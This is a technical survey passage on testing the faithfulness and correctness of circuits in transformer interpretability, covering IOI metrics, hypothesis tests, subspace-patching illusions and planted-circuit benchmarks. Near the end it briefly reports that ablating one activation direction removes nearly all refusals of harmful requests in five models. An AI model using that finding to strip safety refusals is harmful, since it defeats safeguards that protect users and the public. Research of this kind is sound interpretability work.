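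The evidence for relevance patching (RelP) is more modest on circuits than on agreement with activation patching. On subject-verb agreement, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found RelP's circuits of sparse-autoencoder features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation. That supports RelP as a fast way to find circuits. But RelP's large gains in correlation over attribution patching on IOI don't imply equally large gains in faithfulness.

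### How the test changes the IOI circuit's score

The same circuit can receive very different faithfulness scores depending on the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven studies and found that no two used the same test. They then varied the test for the IOI circuit.

Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% by ablating heads, although they describe the circuit as a set of edges. Ablating only heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including connections that the circuit leaves out. They overwrote the ablated heads with average activations from prompts containing three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues found that changing these choices moved the score in both directions:

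| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Higher; with the circuit's token positions, the median is well over 100% |
| Use activations from one random-name prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Compute the average activation from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than where it comes second |
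| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The change from heads to edges is the most worrying, because ablating edges at the specified token positions best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. A median well over 100% means the isolated circuit scores the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model does.

The last row concerns only the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Prompts on which the model has almost no preference can dominate the second average because their denominators are close to zero.

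The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit overshoots on some prompts and fails on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge from the input to an attention head carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt of the same length. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt of the same length changes nothing, so the edge isn't part of the circuit under that ablation.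 But replacing it with zero destroys the position information, so the edge is essential under zero ablation.

The choice of ablation affected an earlier benchmark. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuits with zero ablation, but tested search methods that replaced activations with those from other prompts, or approximated the effect of doing so. The methods appeared to miss edges. Two of the three methods also worked with whole components instead of edges. When Miller and colleagues adapted those two to work with edges, and used the same ablation to search for circuits as to define the correct ones, all three methods recovered the correct circuits perfectly.

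A circuit made of edges should be tested by ablating edges, and one that specifies token positions by ablating at those positions. The replacement value depends on what the researcher wants to explain. For example, if the circuit should include the mechanism that recognises that a name comes next, the ablation has to remove that information. Average activations from other IOI prompts would preserve it.

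### Hypothesis tests and random circuits

A faithfulness score of 87% means little without a comparison, because larger circuits tend to be more faithful regardless of which edges they contain. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes statistical tests that provide a comparison, three of them strict.

**Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to have the higher score. The circuit fails if the data show that its chance of scoring higher differs from 50% by more than 10 percentage points.

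**Independence.** After the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score on it. If the two scores are still dependent, some information about the task remains outside the circuit.

The **minimality** test checks whether removing each edge in the circuit changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To measure the effect of an irrelevant edge, the test adds a random path to the circuit and then removes one of the new edges. It repeats this up to 10,000 times and compares the resulting changes in score with the change from removing each real edge.

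The tests covered six published circuits, two from compiled transformers and four from trained ones. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing a name that appeared earlier.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
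| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| End year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test depends only on whether the circuit or the model scores higher, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 10 too high on half the prompts and 10 too low on the rest passes. It is therefore best to report the average size of the error as well. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data do not provide enough evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

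A circuit that fails the minimality test may still need some of the flagged edges, because the test removes only one edge at a time. In the three-component example, it would flag both A and B, although removing both destroys most of the behaviour. Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. The end-year circuit could lose about half its edges without becoming less faithful, and the IOI circuit about 20%. Some of the removable IOI edges may belong to backup heads, which this check would treat as unnecessary.

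The sufficiency test compares a candidate circuit with random ones. The researchers build the random circuits from paths that run from the embeddings to the logits, so that dead ends don't make the comparison too easy. They test whether the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the candidate has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them.

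A natural first test is to compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size, which separates the effect of which edges it contains from the effect of how many. Small circuits pass this test easily, since a few random paths will rarely perform the task, so Shi and colleagues increased the size of the random circuits. The docstring and induction circuits still did better than random circuits with 30% of the full model's edges, and the IOI and end-year circuits did better even at 90%. These circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, although none of them passed all the strict tests.

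A final test is whether ablating the candidate circuit itself does more damage than ablating a random circuit of equal size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuit's edges came from outside the candidate, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

This knockout test has a flaw when the replacement values come from token swaps. On the IOI and end years tasks, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the candidate circuit. Ablating everything produces the corrupted run, while ablating only the circuit mixes clean and corrupted signals and may push the output further from normal. The problem disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

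### Sequential tests

Researchers often look at the results while an evaluation is running and stop once the score looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a fixed number of prompts, so stopping this way can lower its chance of containing the true average below 95%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that they all contain the true average. A researcher can then stop at any point without invalidating the result.

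The simplest version divides the allowed error of δ = 0.05 among all possible stopping points. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after n prompts extends this far on each side of the average:

bₙ = √[ log(2/δₙ) / (2n) ], with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

After 2,000 prompts, bₙ is 0.070. The corresponding interval for a fixed sample size would extend only 0.030, so being able to check at any time more than doubles the width.

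A second version narrows the interval by taking into account how much the scores vary. For each possible average m, it simulates a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the true average is not m. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out every m for which the gambler reaches 20. When the scores vary little, it rules out wrong values of m quickly. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this version reduced the interval's half-width after 2,000 prompts from about 0.070 to 0.005.

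Asiaee applied the method to five sets of heads from the IOI circuit. The score is the share of the clean logit difference recovered by restoring those heads in the corrupted run. The last two columns give the number of prompts the betting method needed to establish an average score of at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts for 0.90 | Prompts for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
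| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

These figures don't measure circuit faithfulness as defined above, because restoring heads in a corrupted run leaves the rest of the network in place instead of ablating it. The three-head set contains only name movers, whose clean activations already carry the results of the earlier steps, so it can recover 96% of the logit difference even though it leaves out the heads that find the repeated name.

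The method also limits each prompt's score to between 0 and 1. A recovery of 300% counts as a perfect 1, so the average doesn't show the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. Researchers who test many circuits and report the best one need a further correction, such as dividing δ by the number of circuits.

Asiaee doesn't report the recovery of random sets of equal size for IOI, so it is unclear how unusual a recovery of 0.96 is. The framework already allows paired comparisons, so it could include this control. On each prompt, a researcher would score the candidate and a newly drawn random set with the same number of heads and record the difference, adding prompts until the confidence sequence excludes zero. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the candidate would make the control stricter, because restoring late heads can return the answer without the steps that produced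 it.

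## Judging whether a faithful circuit is the correct explanation

A faithfulness score measures how much of the behaviour a circuit preserves. It doesn't show whether other circuits would preserve as much, or what the parts of this one compute. Whether that matters depends on what the researcher claims. Papers about circuits often mix four claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | IOI example | Evidence needed |
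|---|---|---|
| Importance: these components matter | Replacing a name mover head's output lowers the logit difference | Measured effects on matched prompts |
| Sufficiency: this set is enough | The 26 heads keep most of the logit difference when the others are ablated | A joint ablation with stated settings |
| Uniqueness or minimality: no other set, or no smaller set, is enough | No other set of 26 heads does as well | A search over the alternatives |
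| Algorithm: these parts carry out these steps | S-inhibition heads send a signal that steers the name movers away from "John" | Interventions on intermediate values, with outcomes that the algorithm predicts |

Claims that a component is important are the easiest to support, because activation patching measures the component's effect directly. Finding no effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant, since a backup component may be compensating for it.

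A minimal circuit may not be unique. In the three-component example, A with C and B with C are both 100% faithful and no smaller set is, so both are minimal.

A common test of an algorithm claim has four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a small program with named variables. For IOI, one variable could record whether the repeated name came first or second.
2. Map each variable to some of the network's activations.
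3. Run the network on a base prompt, but replace the activations for one variable with their values from a source prompt.
4. Make the same swap in the program and check whether the two outputs match.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches over many prompt pairs. Researchers often find the mapping with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for directions in activation space that behave like the variable. An IIA of 100% means that the program predicted the network's output under every swap tried, but a different program might do so too.

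### Counting every explanation of a small network

An earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025), tested whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. The researchers trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that the researchers could enumerate the candidate explanations. They used two strategies. In the first, they found circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour and then interpreted them. In the second, they started with an algorithm and searched the network for activations that matched the algorithm's variables.

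In one XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the function perfectly. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of roughly 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Starting from algorithms instead gave 159 perfect mappings.

The same neurons can have two interpretations. For example, a circuit could compute the XOR of two binary inputs with two hidden neurons. Neuron h₁ is 1 if at least one input is 1, and h₂ is 1 only if both are. The output is 1 when h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. A researcher could describe the output neuron as computing "h₁ and not h₂" or "h₁ XOR h₂". The descriptions differ only when h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, and no input produces that state. An interchange intervention can force the state and show which description holds there, but the choice then depends on behavior that may have little to do with how the network computes XOR.

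The problem also occurred beyond XOR. The researchers tested different network sizes and networks trained on several functions, and found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

These counts don't carry over to language models. Varied text should rule out explanations that four input combinations cannot, but a language model has far more candidate explanations, and nobody can enumerate them. Some direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, cited in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026). They penalised overlap during the search and argued that several structurally distinct circuits can support the same task in a language model.

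### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Networks may store a feature as a direction that combines many neurons, so researchers sometimes patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

a + ((a′ − a) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as intended without revealing how the model normally works. This happens when v is the sum of two unrelated directions. The activation along the first differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output. The second direction can affect the output, but the activation along it stays almost constant on ordinary prompts, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Patching along v uses the difference in the first direction to change the activation along the second.

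Their toy network has three hidden values. H₁ and H₃ both copy the input, H₂ is always 0, and the output is 2H₂ + H₃. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching from the second run into the first along the direction that combines H₁ and H₂ equally changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. The patch seems to show that this direction carries the input to the output, but H₁ has no connection to the output and H₂ is never active in a normal run. Replacing both H₁ and H₂ with their full values from the second run gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

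Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction in the MLP of layer 8 that encodes which name came first in an IOI sentence. The next table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference, where 0% means no effect and more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

| What they patched at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
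|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the whole MLP slightly raised the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a patch can succeed even if the MLP has learned nothing relevant. They saw a stronger pattern in GPT-2 XL, where patching a learned MLP direction changed which facts the model recalled.

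The residual stream direction passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues also confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to it, as the IOI circuit predicts. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because later layers get all their information through it, so there is no parallel route around the patch.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, although Geiger also co-wrote the paper they are replying to. They regard the dormant pathway as a real part of the network's causal structure. They also consider flipping 4.2% of predictions a failure to find any relevant structure, since they have seen an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of around 85% in other work.

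Their technical objection is that the check, which removes the part of a direction that the output weights ignore, can reject a correct direction. In the toy network, everyone agrees that H₃ carries the signal. Removing the ignored part of the H₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the check. The dormant direction scores better, at 2.6 by the same calculation.

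Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining vector to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expect to make the problem worse. But in the toy network, rescaling gives an output of exactly 5 for both directions, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The check fails to separate the two directions with or without rescaling. Patching whole components separates them, since replacing H₃ gives 5 and replacing H₁ and H₂ gives 1.

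Much of the remaining dispute is about which claim the patch supports. The MLP direction can influence GPT-2's answer, but the evidence does not support the claim that GPT-2 uses it to track the order of names on ordinary prompts.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often confuse validation with identification. Validation shows what changed after an intervention, while identification explains why that change points to one mechanism and excludes the others. Economists who report a causal effect have to state the assumptions under which their data determine it, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

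Circuit claims based on activation patching depend on three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant one, and the output metric captures the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect does not show that any of these assumptions holds.

The argument applies more strongly to some of the four claims than to others. Measuring the effect of a particular swap requires no such assumptions, because the researcher makes the swap and observes the result. The researcher does need assumptions to infer from that effect what the network does without the swap, or to conclude that no other pathway exists.

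Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers for these problems. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have falsified its causal claim, but three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a validation metric to support a causal claim without separating validation from identification, and three more partly did so.

These papers were chosen deliberately and coded by one person, so the figures don't estimate how common the practice is. Two people then coded 30 papers independently. They again found no dedicated section on assumptions, and counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how disagreements were settled. But they read only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would hardly ever reveal whether the paper has such a section, so the count of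 zero adds almost no evidence.

Agreement between the coders was also weak. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted validation for identification. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the exact counts depend on the coding rules.

Their criticism that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern about parallel pathways in the IOI study is partly unfair. Wang and colleagues defined a completeness test and discovered the backup heads, although they left open whether still other pathways exist.

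The conceptual argument doesn't depend on the audit. Lin and Liu ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the identification strategy, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They recognise that these statements could become boilerplate, and they leave it to reviewers to prevent this.

### Consistency across prompts and specificity to a task

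A circuit can pass an ablation test because it contains components that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore also test for consistency and specificity. A consistent circuit uses mostly the same units on different prompts for a task, and a specific circuit matters more for its own task than for others.

They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores from EAP-IG or relevance patching (RelP). The task circuit consisted of units that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that belonged to the task circuit. For specificity, they compared accuracy losses after setting circuits to zero:

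specificity gap = loss on a task from ablating its own circuit − average loss on that task from ablating the other tasks' circuits

| Units | Method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

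Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but barely specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but most of the neurons changed from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

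Much of the lack of specificity probably comes from including whole MLP blocks in the circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Setting a whole MLP block to zero removes much unrelated computation, so the test partly reflects the size of the components. Li and Subramani report that their conclusions also hold with mean ablation, so zero ablation alone is unlikely to be the cause.

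Consistency doesn't guarantee importance either. The component circuits for Boolean logic were consistent, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and type. On IOI, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, perhaps because the known IOI mechanism consists of attention heads, which a circuit of MLP neurons leaves out.

### When comparison choices create the agreement

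Sheng and Fu show that whether two models appear to share a circuit can depend on how researchers compare their circuits. They trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They generated the proofs from fixed rules while varying names and irrelevant premises. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero.

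The circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes about as much as a random baseline. The top ten attention heads from the same extracted graphs overlapped far more, but many heads had equal scores, and the software broke these ties in a fixed order. Breaking the ties at random sharply reduced the overlap.

Suppose the same 100 heads tie for ten places in both models. If the software always takes the lowest-numbered heads, it selects the same ten in each model, and the 100% overlap comes entirely from the numbering. If it selected at random, the models would share one head on average.

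Some of the other findings were more stable. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph, from a compact circuit that preserves the prediction to a wider one that also includes supporting connections. Within each kind, the ranking of training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention. They recommend that researchers report which kind of graph a claim is about, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

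### What a finite experiment can certify

Even a precise claim about a mechanism may need more experiments than anyone can run. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate the minimum. They define D*, the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. To certify the claim with an error probability of at most α, an experiment needs on average at least this many interventions:

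minimum number of interventions = log(1/α) / D*

If D* is zero, no amount of data is enough. One of their examples is a pair of networks, one recurrent and one feed-forward, that give identical outputs for every input at a fixed delay, so testing inputs and outputs at that delay can never distinguish them. But recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

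A circuit is tested by replacing the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token with their outputs on a donor prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then ranks the donor's answer first. The claim "at most k heads suffice" means that swapping some set of k or fewer heads succeeds on more than a stated share of prompts, such as 90%, so finding one such set is enough to establish it.

The number of interventions needed depends on how far that set's success rate is above the threshold. With α = 0.05 and a threshold of 90%, a set that succeeds 95% of the time requires at least about 180 interventions, while one that succeeds 91% of the time requires about 5,200. Simply comparing the success rate on a batch of prompts with the threshold is risky. With 100 prompts, it accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point, and with 2,000 prompts it still accepted 16%.

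The researchers tested seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they registered the claim, the candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set suffices, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions was within the registered range for 89% of the certified claims.

Showing that no smaller set suffices requires evidence against every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The results established the exact minimum for six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from one family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the smaller and larger models needed three.

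Uniqueness is harder to establish because it also requires ruling out the other sets of the same size. This is feasible for pairs of heads. In each of five retrained versions of GPT-2 small, exactly one pair reached the 90% threshold on a fixed collection of 2,048 IOI prompt pairs. But GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10²⁸ possible sets of 26 heads, so nobody could show by exhaustive testing that the published IOI circuit is the only one of its size.

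GPT-2 small needed only three heads in this test. This doesn't contradict the 26-head circuit, because the certificate shows only that these three heads can carry the finished answer at the last token, as with the name movers that Asiaee restored. It therefore doesn't support a claim about the algorithm the model used to work out the answer.

### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can also test a discovery method on a network whose circuit they built themselves. The Tracr compiler turns a short program into transformer weights that implement it. The resulting networks are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero and each feature has its own subspace, whereas features in ordinary networks often overlap.

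In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks with known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to chosen heads or MLPs and trained the network to respond to interchange interventions as the program would. That alone could still let unassigned components affect the output, so their stricter version also swaps activations in those components and penalises any change in the answer. They trained the main models until both kinds of intervention gave the intended result on all the validation data.

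The collection contains 85 networks based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified IOI circuit. On the 16 networks in the main evaluation, ACDC recovered the planted circuits clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain edge attribution patching did poorly. These results are more direct evidence about circuit discovery than overlap with a circuit that researchers worked out by hand, which may be wrong.

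Still, good performance on planted circuits may not carry over to ordinary language models. Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so it has few features that could overlap. The IOI network has only six layers, and each step of its simplified circuit occupies a whole layer. The unassigned components are inactive only on the kinds of input used in training, and they can still add a constant to the output. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off for sparse autoencoders, where toy models have known features but may not generalise, and realistic tasks require extensive prior knowledge of the circuit.

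Training a network to contain a planted circuit makes one description of the network correct, but other descriptions may fit the same interventions. Which edges belong to the correct circuit can also depend on the ablation used, as Miller and colleagues showed with their compiled example.

### When several explanations can be right

Finding more than one faithful circuit is not always a problem, because the network may have several routes to the same answer, as GPT-2 small does with its name movers and their backups. A complete explanation should then include all the routes. To check for redundancy, a researcher can ablate the parts found only in one circuit and see whether the other takes over.

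Two descriptions can also both be true at different levels of detail. "GPT-2 finds the repeated name and predicts the other one" is compatible with an account of which heads do this. Wu and colleagues give a simpler example, the function x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways. Two descriptions conflict only if they predict different results for the same intervention.

Deciding whether two explanations conflict can take further research. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their conclusions could not be compared because their methods differed.

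Many practical claims don't require an explanation to be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses a pragmatic standard under which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the model. For example, He and colleagues showed that removing a single direction stops five models from refusing most harmful requests. The models originally refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful test requests, but none refused more than 1.4% afterward. This result is useful even if removing other directions has the same effect.

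Preventing a behaviour is different because it requires knowing every route that can produce it. Disabling one sufficient circuit may achieve little if a backup takes over.

### Further tests of an explanation

The simplest test is to try the circuit on new prompts. These should differ in sentence template, word order and subject matter, because another sample from the same generator can repeat the same accidental patterns. Lan and colleagues recommend using several prompt distributions, reporting failures and running the method on null baselines, such as models with random weights. Makelov and colleagues' result with random MLP weights shows how informative such a baseline can be.

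Researchers can use related tasks to test whether a circuit does the specific job described in the explanation. Sheng and Fu compared proofs that need one rule with proofs that combine several. They identified components that appeared in the circuit for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the individual rules. In a sparse model trained with reinforcement learning, ablating these components reduced accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule proofs. This selective loss is stronger evidence that the components help combine rules than a general loss of accuracy would be.

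Predictions are more convincing if researchers write them down before running the experiment, along with the results that would count against the explanation. For IOI, they could predict that swapping the S-inhibition heads' output between two sentences with opposite name orders will redirect the name movers' attention, and state by how much. A prediction is most useful if a rival explanation implies a different result. "Ablating the circuit will hurt performance" is a weak test because almost every explanation implies it.

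Agreement between discovery methods can also help, but the evidence so far is mixed. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, measured as the number of heads and MLP blocks in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two random circuits that each contained a tenth of the components would overlap by about 0.05, so the methods agree more than they would by chance. But EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

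Close agreement between methods is limited support for a circuit if the methods share a weakness. EAP-IG and RelP, for example, both multiply an activation difference by a coefficient from a backward pass, and both score each unit separately. A stronger comparison would pair one of them with a method that removes components cumulatively, such as ACDC, and with a study of what the selected heads attend to. If the methods select different components, a researcher can ablate the ones that only one method found, first with the shared components intact and then with them ablated too. Damage that appears only when the shared components are also ablated suggests redundancy, while no damage in either case suggests that the extra components don't belong in the circuit.
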